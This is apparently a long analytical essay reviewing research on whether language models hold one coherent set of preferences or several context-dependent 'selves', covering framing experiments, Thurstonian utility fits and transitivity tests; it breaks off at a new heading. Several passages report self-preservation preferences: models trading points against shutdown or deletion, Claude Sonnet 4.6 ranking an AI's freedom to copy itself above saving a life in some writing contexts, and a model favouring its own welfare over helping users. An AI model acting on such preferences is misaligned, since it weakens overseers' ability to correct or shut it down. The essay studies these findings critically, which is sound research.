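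A full test would separate the explanations better than most wording experiments do. If the cause is symmetric noise, the rate at which the model chooses one option in a pair and the rate at which it prices that option higher must both be above 50 percent or both below it. If the cause is that the comparisons are hard, the model should overprice the long shot when it states values in money but not when it states them as chances. If the model has a cautious self for choosing and a bold self for valuing, the bold self should favour the long shot in both units, since both tasks ask for a value. Someone who believes in several selves could add a third for questions about chances, but that would only restate the data.

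The experimenter would need to avoid the textbook gambles, which may be in a model's training data. The two gambles would also need different average payoffs. Shubatt and Yang's two gambles have the same average payoff, so a model that multiplied each prize by its probability would price both at $4.47.

### Stated values and choices in scenarios

The best-studied comparison between ways of asking models sets the values a model endorses in general against the values its decisions favour in particular cases. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. When researchers change the way of asking, they can easily change the case too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) adds context to six basic questions about risk to make 39 versions. One change replaces "100 individuals are saved" with "200 individuals die", but these describe the same outcome only if 300 people are at risk.

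Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, kept the questions fixed and varied the answers a model could give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often each one won. For a second, revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions, and rated each value by its wins and losses. The model had to pick a side in the forced version of each task, but in the expanded version it could also say that it had no preference or that the answer depends. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings.

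The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When models had to choose in both tasks, agreement varied widely between models. Allowing neutral answers in the stated task raised agreement markedly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so the typical gap between a value's positions in the two rankings fell from nearly six places to between three and four.

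Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to near zero or below for many models. This may be because the models made few choices from which to rank their values, rather than because the rankings conflict. Mistral's 8B models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. In the stated task, every model gave them at least 48.2 percent of the time, and some did so almost always. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that answers neutrally 90 percent of the time leaves only 12 comparisons for ranking them all. The correlations exclude only models with neutrality rates above 99 percent.

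The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is more informative. If Llama has one ranking of values and forced answers to near-ties add noise, removing the near-ties should bring the stated ranking closer to the revealed one, as it did. If a stating self and an acting self had unrelated rankings, we would have no reason to expect more agreement after removing the stating self's weak opinions.

Noise alone would have to be extreme to explain the whole rise, however. Random error reduces the correlation between two measurements according to a standard approximation:

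observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ · r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the measurements, meaning how well each one correlates with a fresh measurement of the same kind. If only the stated ranking's reliability changed, it must have risen by a factor of (0.7/0.2)², or about 12. Reliability cannot exceed 1, so the forced ranking must have started at about 0.08 or less. Hardly any of it should reappear when someone rewords the questions and swaps the order of the values.

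If the forced ranking reappears, it has a systematic cause. If the values were listed in the same order each time, the model could have a habit of picking the first one. The model could also have a second ranking that applies only to forced questions about values in general, but anyone who proposes this would have to explain why that ranking loses its influence when the model is allowed to say "it depends".

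Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring models' decisions closer to their stated rankings by putting each model's own ranking in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and rerunning the dilemmas. If the list gave a stating self control, the decisions should have followed its ranking. The match improved modestly for a few models, including Gemma 3 4B, but got worse for many, and consistently so for the Claude models. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues had found that such prompts improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values and only 4 percent with six. A list of 16 values may be hard to apply to a dilemma, so the failure is only weak evidence against a stating self.

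### Trading points against shutdown and deletion

Another way to test whether a model has a preference is to increase the penalty for one option and see whether the model's choices change. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each level.

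Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed meaningful trade-offs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually stopped choosing 3 as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. The other four combinations showed a sharp switch. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as there was any threat of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only from about level 5. Another 17 combinations were classed as weak trade-offs and the remaining 26 as none.

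The count of five includes only combinations in which the share of answers choosing 3 moved in one direction across all eleven levels. This rule is strict. Even if a model's true rate of choosing 3 fell steadily from 95 to 5 percent, sampling error with 50 answers at each level would usually produce at least one small rise, which would put the combination in a lower category. At least eight of the "weak" combinations had swings of more than 80 percentage points, including four in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that went from 0 to 100 percent.

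A flat response also doesn't show that a model lacks a preference. The prompt told each model that its goal was to maximise its points, so a model that always chose 3 may have been following instructions. It may also have preferred to avoid the penalty, but less strongly than it preferred one extra point. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preference structures. Even if they are right, this would not show that a model has several preference structures, each unified.

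### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires ask a model to describe itself instead of choosing between options. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models two standard personality tests, in which the models rated a total of 71 statements from 1 to 5. They presented the statements in 250 different orders and also used 100 paraphrases. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3.

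The order of the questions mattered only when the model could see the earlier conversation, because otherwise it saw each question alone. Keeping the history greatly increased variation in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. In a small model, the first few answers may bring out a self that then completes the questionnaire, or the model may just copy its recent answers.

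Some statements in the tests are reversed, which helps distinguish these possibilities. A model playing an outgoing character should agree that it is talkative and disagree that it is reserved, while a model that repeats its last rating will agree with both. If a model has several selves, its answers to many questions should vary together, which independent noise would not produce. The reported standard deviations cannot show whether this happens because they describe one question at a time.

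Reasoning increased variation in most of the models tested, although the models usually became more certain of the rating they gave. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and then gives the answer that follows from it, so the randomness enters through the reasoning, before the rating. Random sampling of words is enough to start a model on different arguments, though different justifications could also come from different selves.

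If the variation comes from switching between personas, telling a model which persona to adopt should reduce it. A prompt describing a Buddhist monk did reduce it, but one describing a person with schizophrenia increased it. The monk prompt may have reduced variation only by pushing answers toward the end of the scale, where they have less room to vary, and the model may have been portraying schizophrenia as inconsistency. Tosato and colleagues propose that training on varied texts leaves a model simulating many personalities at once, but their experiments do not distinguish this from ordinary sensitivity to context.

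### When a model may have no preference

All three explanations require the model to have at least one preference. A fourth possibility is that on many questions it has none, and being forced to choose only makes it appear to have one. Labels or wording could then decide the answer, as labels did between identical portfolios, and changing them would produce reversals even if the model had no second ranking.

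This could be common, since every model in *Mind the Gap* gave neutral answers in nearly half or more of the comparisons between values. A forced choice would also have turned many of the "uncertain" answers in Zhang and colleagues' advice study into yes or no.

In an informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks such as writing a poem, designing a sea creature and helping to make a deadly virus. When they could answer freely, both often refused to choose between two harmful tasks. A structured format hid these refusals by requiring them to name one. The strength of the estimated preferences also changed, but the same tasks ranked above and below "do nothing" in both formats.

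The same experiment tested whether ratings of single tasks add up when a model chooses between two-task sequences. They roughly did, which is hard to explain if the answers are arbitrary. In one exception, Haiku rated "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. A single utility function could produce this if a second task adds less value than the first, or adds effort.

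However, a model can have a preference and still give a neutral answer. Even someone who knows what to do in every particular case could sensibly answer "it depends" when asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness. That answer is harder to defend when a dilemma supplies the details, but training may have taught the model to avoid taking sides. Adding neutral options can also change the relative odds of choosing each of the original options.

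Ties can hide real differences too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model that scored answers separately gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs. When the researchers had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, and the comparisons recovered information about quality that the scores had lost. This shows that a forced comparison can reveal a weak but real distinction, though the result may not carry over to a model's own preferences because the task was to judge answers against a standard.

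Slightly improving one option can help distinguish indifference, the lack of a ranking, and a weak preference. If a model is exactly indifferent between A and B, it should choose A once A is made slightly better. If it has no ranking of the two, it may remain undecided. If it weakly prefers B, it should switch to A once the improvement is large enough, and the improvement needed should be about the same under different wordings, provided that the experimenter balances the order of the options.

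### What a stating self and an acting self would have to predict

If a model had one self that endorses values and another that acts on them, each would need a ranking of values that holds beyond the task in which researchers found it. The stating self's ranking should predict answers to reworded comparisons, numerical ratings and questionnaires about the same values. The acting self's ranking should predict decisions in new dilemmas and in games with penalties, and it should stay the same when the model is allowed to abstain. Mahajan and colleagues compare stated rankings with revealed ones, but comparing forced and unforced decisions in the same dilemmas would test the acting self more directly.

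The difference between the two rankings must also be larger than what other format changes produce. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 value dilemmas in Korean and in English. The rate at which a model chose a given side changed by about 20 percentage points on average, and two to six dilemmas flipped. If a change of language alone can do this, some disagreement between stated values and decisions needs no special explanation.

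Principle and practice can differ without being inconsistent. Someone who generally ranks privacy above protection may still break a confidence to save a life, because the stakes are unusually high. A single utility function over outcomes allows this. To distinguish this from a switch between selves, an experimenter could describe one case in full and vary only the task, asking what the model would do, what it thinks is right and how good each outcome is. Because the stakes are fixed, a model with a single utility function should rank the outcomes the same way in all three tasks, apart from noise and response habits. If the model instead switches between two selves, its ranking should change with the task, and the same change should reappear in other cases where the selves' rankings differ.

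## Experiments that change the surrounding task

In real use, language models make most choices as part of a larger task, such as writing an article or advising a customer. A model with one utility function should rank the same outcomes the same way whatever the task. To test whether models do this, researchers keep the options fixed and change the surrounding task, or deployment context.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

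The best case for a single utility function comes from an experiment with no surrounding task. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they tested only a sample, favouring outcomes that had come up rarely and pairs whose estimated utilities were close.

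They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. Whenever an outcome comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that x has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while y has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The combined spread is 1, so the chooser picks x about 73 percent of the time. Doubling both spreads lowers this to 62 percent without changing the ranking.

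This account assumes a single ranking plus noise, but some outcomes can be noisier than others. Such a chooser can violate strong stochastic transitivity but not moderate stochastic transitivity, and its majority preferences can't form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles in randomly drawn sets of three outcomes. Deciding every pair by coin toss would make a quarter of the sets cyclic, but the rate in the largest models was below 1 percent.

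Coherence rose with scale, which the researchers often approximated with a model's score on a general knowledge test. In more capable models, the fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fit, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. On these, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the ranking had some influence outside the format used to measure it.

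The models still favoured a label in some pairs. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think models answer this way to express indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predicted other choices much better. But a small bias towards one label, like the one Buchanan and Foster measured in their portfolio study, would produce the same answers even if the models weren't using the label to express anything.

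In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions or changed the labels. They also stayed stable when the questions came after a long software problem the model had been asked to fix. This last check is the closest to a change of deployment context, but the choice was unrelated to the software, and the model could finish the job without choosing an outcome.

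From these results, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that capable models have coherent value systems, which researchers can measure and change. They did not test whether a model has one utility function or several, and a fixed weighted sum of several selves' utilities would also pass their tests.

### The same choice in five pieces of writing

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* embedded choices in writing tasks. It presented the same pairs of options in a plain prompt, called neutral, and in requests for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. A line before the options named the type of text, and a line after them told the model to reason within that text before choosing. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning. Five models made over 1.2 million choices in total: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

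In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two asked which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers asked about each of the 105 pairs 20 times in every context. For each model, question and pair of contexts, they tested whether the choices differed, using only the roughly 80 percent of answers that stayed the same when the order of the countries changed. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these 300 tests, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance at the threshold they used. The share ranged from 25 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 55 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

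To see whether smaller changes would do the same, the researchers ran two further checks on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of text | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The temperature result is what chance would produce, and three significant results out of 30 are not clearly more than chance. However, the paraphrases changed only a few words, for example by asking the model to "compose" a Reddit post. Larger changes in wording might have had more effect.

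The effect of context itself held up well. With paraphrased instructions, it was significant in 31 of 60 comparisons, and at temperatures between 0.2 and 0.8, it was significant in 25 to 31. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer at once without reasoning, the number rose to 41. Without reasoning, the model's answers also depended less on the order of the countries, which makes differences between contexts easier to detect.

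Context made a significant difference in 40 percent of comparisons on matters of taste and 31 percent on matters of fact. When Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning, its choices about life expectancy differed in nine of the ten pairs of contexts, more than for any question of taste. A self with different values has no reason to hold different beliefs about life expectancy, so context must change something other than values, such as how carefully a model recalls facts or which countries the text brings to mind.

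### A shared direction, and no neutral ground

An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche and colleagues found a consistent bias towards the Global North, broadly the richer countries. In the newer experiment, the bias depended on the context. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the average northern country 2.68 places above the average southern one in the neutral prompt, 2.21 places in Reddit posts and school essays, and only 0.67 in vlog scripts. On democracy and life expectancy, it ranked every northern country above every southern one in all five contexts, an average gap of 7.5 places.

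All five models, which come from four companies in three countries, leaned further towards the South in vlog scripts than they did on average across the contexts, and further towards the North in the neutral prompt. Random noise can't easily explain this shared direction, and the researchers suggest that it comes from the models' initial training text. People who make videos about places may write about them differently from people who write essays. A model could have learned this pattern as part of a video maker's character, or as a fact about videos.

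In the second experiment, which compared outcomes of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues used, the rankings under the neutral prompt differed from those in the other contexts more than the rankings for any context except Reddit did. The neutral prompt thus did not produce the average of the other contexts that one might expect from a context-free measurement. The models' reasoning under the neutral prompt was formal and essay-like, with more hedging than in any other context. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured with a bare question may therefore describe how a model chooses when asked a bare question. A user who wants help with a vlog script would see somewhat different choices.

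### Fifty outcomes in five contexts

The second experiment used 50 outcomes in six groups: money, human lives, animals' lives, AI systems gaining power, the model's own survival, and world events. The researchers collected 20 votes on each of the 1,225 pairs in every context, then fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context.

The rankings from any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but on average across the models, 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both results can hold because the correlation depends mostly on large differences in rank. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 allows a typical shift of about four places. Nuclear war can stay near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's disease near the top while most of the other outcomes switch places with those ranked close to them.

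One of the outcomes was an AI system being prevented from copying and modifying itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when it was writing a school essay, for two when it was writing a vlog script, and for none in the other contexts. A safety test that used only the neutral prompt would have missed these reversals.

The shifts were large in several groups, but the evidence on self-preservation is weaker than the researchers suggest when they call it one of the least stable. The group had only four outcomes, and in Qwen and both Llama models their order relative to one another was the same in all five contexts. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which was the lowest value for Claude. Only Mistral's order changed more, with a correlation of 0.4 between its two least similar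 contexts. The outcomes in this group still often moved past outcomes from other groups.

Human lives made up a larger group of 14 outcomes. Half prevented one death in some region, and the other half added one healthy year of life there. A model that values people equally would rank the seven outcomes in each half almost equally, so even a slight effect of context would reorder them. The portfolio and hotel studies found the same pattern when they changed wording and order. Claude's ranking of money is harder to explain by near-ties. In Reddit posts, the model raised its ranking of outcomes in which "you" owe someone money, and the correlation between its two least similar contexts fell to 0.60.

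### Exchange rates between outcomes

If a model has a utility function, researchers can ask how much of one thing it would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues did this by asking about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country. They found that the utility of N units usually followed the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b,

where a and b depend on the good. By this method, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

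Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 for lives in two countries, while b is 0 for the first and 1.15 for the second. Saving one person in the second country then has a utility of 1.15. To match it in the first country, 0.5 · ln(N) must equal 1.15, so ln(N) is 2.3 and the exchange rate, N, is about 10. If b for the second country rises from 1.15 to 1.5, N doubles to about 20. Small changes in utility can therefore change a model's exchange rates a great deal while its ranking stays almost the same.

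The exchange rates in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are a different measure. The outcomes included saving one life in each region but never ten, so the researchers could not calculate how many lives in one region equal one life in another. Instead, they set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If saving 100 dogs had a utility of 1.2 in a news article and receiving $10,000 had a utility of 0.8, the rate would be 1.5. If the utilities in a Reddit post were 1.4 and 0.4, the rate would be 3.5. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest rate in the five contexts by the smallest. In this example, the result would be about 2.3 if the rates in the other three contexts fell between 1.5 and 3.5.

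The median was 1.69 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.68 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.47 on average across the five models. The researchers also report that the rate between a life and a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89, and conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. That doesn't follow, because we can't convert a ratio of two utilities into an amount of money without knowing how utility rises with money. For most people, and apparently for these models, the second million adds less utility than the first.

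Dividing the largest of five estimates by the smallest also gives a number above 1 even when context has no effect, because every estimate contains some error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an error of about 20 percent in each rate will typically make the largest 1.6 times the smallest. An error of about 39 percent would be enough to produce the reported 2.47. The main results do not include the same ratio across five repeated runs of one context, which we need for comparison.

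The evidence about the size of the error is indirect. Each outcome received 980 votes in each context, so its estimated utility should be fairly precise. Qwen's median ratio was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without. The lower figure already includes any error in the estimates, so if they were equally precise in both versions, noise can account for little of the 2.33. But the estimates may have been less precise with reasoning, because reasoning adds randomness. Anyone could check this with the published data by splitting the votes from each context in half and comparing the rates from the two halves.

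Noise is a bigger problem for outcomes close to "no change". If receiving $1 has an estimated utility of 0.10 in one context and 0.05 in another, every rate that divides by that utility doubles, even though the difference could easily be an error. Small divisors probably explain many of the largest ratios, which exceeded about 22 for one pair in ten.

A change in the zero point can also move all the rates together. In Reddit posts, Mistral strongly disliked the outcome in which nothing changes. Suppose this lowers the utility of "no change" by 0.4 and affects no other utility. After the researchers reset "no change" to zero, the dogs go from 1.2 to 1.6 and the $10,000 from 0.8 to 1.2. The rate between them falls from 1.5 to 1.33, even though the model values dogs and money as it did before. The changes in rank are therefore better evidence than the changes in exchange rates. Ranks don't depend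 on a zero point, and the researchers tested them against sampling error.

### Changed values or a suitable post

A ghostwriter drafting a client's Reddit post may favour Brazil because the post needs a lively opinion, while personally still preferring Switzerland. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, and they leave that question to later work.

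The researchers chose writing tasks because, unlike an instruction to play a character, these don't tell the model who to be. The vlog script is a doubtful case because, by the researchers' own description, it requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it. The script produced the largest change in Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries, but a choice made in someone else's voice is poor evidence of the model's own preference.

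One of Claude's shifts also looks like a guess about an author. A crash in the American housing market became relatively more attractive to the model in Reddit posts, where it may have been writing as one of the Reddit users who can't afford a house and would welcome lower prices.

A single utility function could produce this behaviour if the model values giving the user a suitable text. The best choice would then depend on the context, as it does for Salant and Rubinstein's matchmaker, because a choice that suits a school essay may spoil a Reddit post.

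An advocate of composite agency could reply that a simulated Reddit author is the kind of self they mean, provided its ranking holds across many questions. To check whether the model is instead guessing what its readers want to hear, an experimenter could give it new information about them. If the prompt says that these Reddit users are landlords, a model that is guessing should stop favouring a housing crash, while a Reddit self with its own values should be slower to change its preference. The experimenter could also describe the Reddit users in a neutral prompt and ask the model to predict their choices. If the predictions match the choices the model makes in its own Reddit posts, its knowledge of Reddit is enough to explain those choices.

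### What the correlation of 0.96 leaves standing

These results are consistent with a modest version of the single-function view. Each model has one broad ranking of outcomes, which it follows in all five contexts, with adjustments that depend on what it is writing. Someone who measures the utilities with a bare question can predict most choices between outcomes that are far apart in the ranking, but would need to know the context to predict choices between outcomes that are close together.

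The correlation is weaker evidence that the same self is always in charge. Different selves could agree that a nuclear war is worse than owing someone a dollar, and many comparisons among the 50 outcomes are of this sort. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable. Since two models can have similar utilities, two selves within one model could too. Selves with opposing political views would be easier to rule out. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, far lower than any correlation found across the 50 outcomes when the writing task changed.

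Unlike the experiments on gain and loss wording, this experiment used enough frames for the moving-weights test. If there are only two selves, a context that falls a quarter of the way from neutral to vlog on one question must do the same on every other question, apart from noise. With five contexts and more than a thousand pairs of outcomes, the data could rule out any account with four selves or fewer, but not one with five, because having one self for each context would fit any result.

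The researchers don't report such a test, but their published averages are weak evidence against two selves that govern both kinds of question. In Llama 3.3 70B's preferences between northern and southern countries, Reddit was about a quarter of the way from neutral to vlog. If the same two selves also ranked the outcomes, going from neutral to Reddit should have changed those rankings less than going from neutral to vlog. On average across the five models, it changed them more, by 3.5 places compared with 2.5 for vlog. The evidence is weak because the figures for outcomes combine several models and ranks don't move in exact proportion to choice rates.

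### Values in real conversations

Deployed models face a far wider range of tasks than five types of text. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined the values that Claude expressed in 700,000 anonymised conversations. It identified more than 3,000 values, which varied with the task and the values users expressed. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent of conversations and reframed them in 6.6 percent.

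A later study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, reduced these values to a few dimensions. The researchers took 309,815 conversations about subjective questions, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages, and had Claude label which of 339 broader values were present in each response. They then looked for values that tend to appear together and found four scales:

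- from deference to caution
- from warmth to rigour
- from depth to brevity
- from candour to execution, meaning a polished and confident result

The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. On the first scale, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If both models' conversations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 only about 61 percent of the time. Claude also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of it.

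The ends of these scales should not be treated as selves, because a single writer is also warmer in a letter of condolence than in a review of someone's code. The Decoder, another technology news site, reports that the four scales account for only about 15 percent of the variation that remains after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values.

Those controls make the comparison between models and languages fairer, but they can't show whether Claude has several selves. If one self answered questions about relationships and another answered questions about history, controlling for topic would remove the differences between them. Leaving the controls out wouldn't help, because good relationship advice calls for different values from a good account of a war. A researcher would need to see Claude face the same choice in conversations on both topics, and users rarely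 supply one. People who write in different languages may also want different things that the labels don't record. And since Claude did the labelling, it may have judged politeness in Hindi differently from politeness in Russian.

### Realistic tasks with different askers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using tasks that resemble real use and controlling how they ask about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment with 3,600 tasks, most of them from clusters of real requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and had to do the one it preferred, and the researchers used its choices to rank the tasks.

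They repeated the experiment with other instructions. One was casual and didn't require the model to do the task, and another told it that other agents would do whatever it left. Two more asked for the task that seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but we would need the correlation between two runs with identical instructions to know how much.

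The correlation fell to 0.48 when the instructions were to pick the most helpful task. Anthropic concludes that what the model wants to do differs from what it considers most helpful. The two instructions call for different judgments, so this difference is not a framing effect. Someone with a single set of preferences can enjoy designing a new language and still think that a water filter would help more people.

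A second experiment came closer to changing who asks. The model chose between an improvement to its own treatment and either being helpful or preventing harm. The default prompt began with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The model chose an improvement over saving a user a few hours of work 83 percent of the time, but over preventing a minor harm only 12 percent of the time. In the other versions, the question was put plainly, was about future Claude models, or came with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that the preferences changed substantially with who asked and how.

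Only some of those changes concern who is asking. Telling a model that it may undervalue its own welfare gives it a reason to answer differently, and a question about future models is about someone else's treatment. Saying that a welfare team is asking comes closer to changing only the asker, but a sensible chooser might still answer that team differently because it could act on the answer. A test for a second self would change only the asker and include choices between unrelated tasks, such as debugging code and writing a poem.

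## Statistical tests of one ranking against several

Some researchers collect a large table of a model's choices and test statistically whether one ranking, several rankings or no ranking describes it best. They do this because a shift in choices is not enough to tell how many rankings a model has. A response habit or a guess about the user can produce the same shift.

### One ranking against random choice

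Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested whether the answers of 39 models follow any ranking at all. Each model rated its agreement, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. The model chose its ratings freely in the first round, then answered 160 more times by picking one set of five ratings from a list of 100.

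Every set of ratings on a list cost 12 units. In one round, each point of agreement with the first statement cost two units and each point on the others cost one, so ratings of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 used up the budget. To agree more with the first statement, the model had to agree less with the others. In many rounds, disagreeing with some statements, rather than agreeing, cost units.

When a model picks one set over another that would have cost no more, it reveals that it ranks the first at least as high. Andrews explains that, by a theorem of the economist Afriat, choices from budgets fit some utility function if and only if these revealed preferences satisfy a consistency condition. Seror scored each model by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove all violations, with 1 meaning no shrinking was needed, and compared its score with those of 1,000 datasets of random picks from the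 same lists.

Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95 percent of their random datasets, and chance alone would produce about two. Their scores were still low. The lowest was 0.333, which means that the contradictions disappear only if a rejected answer counts as affordable when it costs a third of the budget or less. Seror points out that a list of 100 sets may leave out the answer a model prefers, which lowers its score. In a study by Chen and colleagues that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, but it only had to divide budgets between two goods.

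Passing the test shows that a model's choices are more orderly than random ones, but not how many selves it has, since several selves combined with fixed weights would also pass. Failing isn't a sign of several selves either, because several models picked "Option 1" in every restricted round. Seror also sorted choices into groups that one utility function could explain, but each group combined choices from different models. The same method could sort the 160 choices of a single model. If a few groups were enough to explain those choices, that would be informative if random choices needed many more.

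Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role. He cites Wen's finding that giving a model a role, such as economist, substantially reduced its consistency. If Wen measured consistency within each role, the result counts against the idea that a role brings out a self with stable preferences.

### Testing for one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues made the most direct comparison between one ranking and several. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented all 1,225 possible pairs in each task to each model in both orders, with random letters as labels for the options. They repeated this under four prompts, which differed in wording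 and in whether they assigned a role, such as professional comedian.

The researchers first tested whether one ranking with noise could explain the choices. Such a ranking obeys strong stochastic transitivity if every error comes from the same distribution. They put the items in order of their average win rates, took every set of three and calculated

shortfall = max(P(AB), P(BC)) − P(AC),

counting negative values as zero. If a model picks joke A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent and A over C 65 percent, the shortfall is 0.15. The test statistic is the average over all 19,600 sets of three.

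Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, the researchers scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve relating choice rates to the gap between scores, requiring only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task.

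In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made a cycle of choices that breaks even the weak rule. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Different prompts could have triggered different rankings, so the researchers repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The violations persisted in all eight. The median excess over the simulations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

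Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices if the errors are independent and identically distributed. This doesn't rule out a single ranking with other kinds of error because, as the phone-plan example showed, a chooser with one ranking breaks the strong rule when some pairs are harder to compare than others.

Fixing the order also leaves position bias in the data. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, with a gap of 0.5 logits between A and B and 1.5 between B and C, and adds 1 logit to whichever option comes first. The table shows the result when the prompts list C before A and A before B.

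| Pair | Gap in logits | Effect of position | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | +1 | 0.82 |
| B over C | 1.5 | −1 | 0.62 |
| A over C | 2.0 | −1 | 0.73 |

The strong rule requires at least 0.82 for A over C, so the model breaks it even though it has only one ranking and a constant habit. Averaging the rates over the two orders makes them satisfy the rule again. The pooled data average the orders but also mix the four prompts, so a better check would average the orders within each prompt. Chawla and colleagues describe how to average the orders, but their table of controls gives results only for fixed orders.

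The letter labels are a further problem because, according to the published algorithm, the program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every prompt, order and repetition. If a model favours "A" over "Q", the same joke benefits every time that pair comes up, so neither pooling the data nor fixing the conditions removes the effect. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated with fixed labels but concentrate on prompts and order. Drawing new letters for every run would remove the problem.

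### The mixture model

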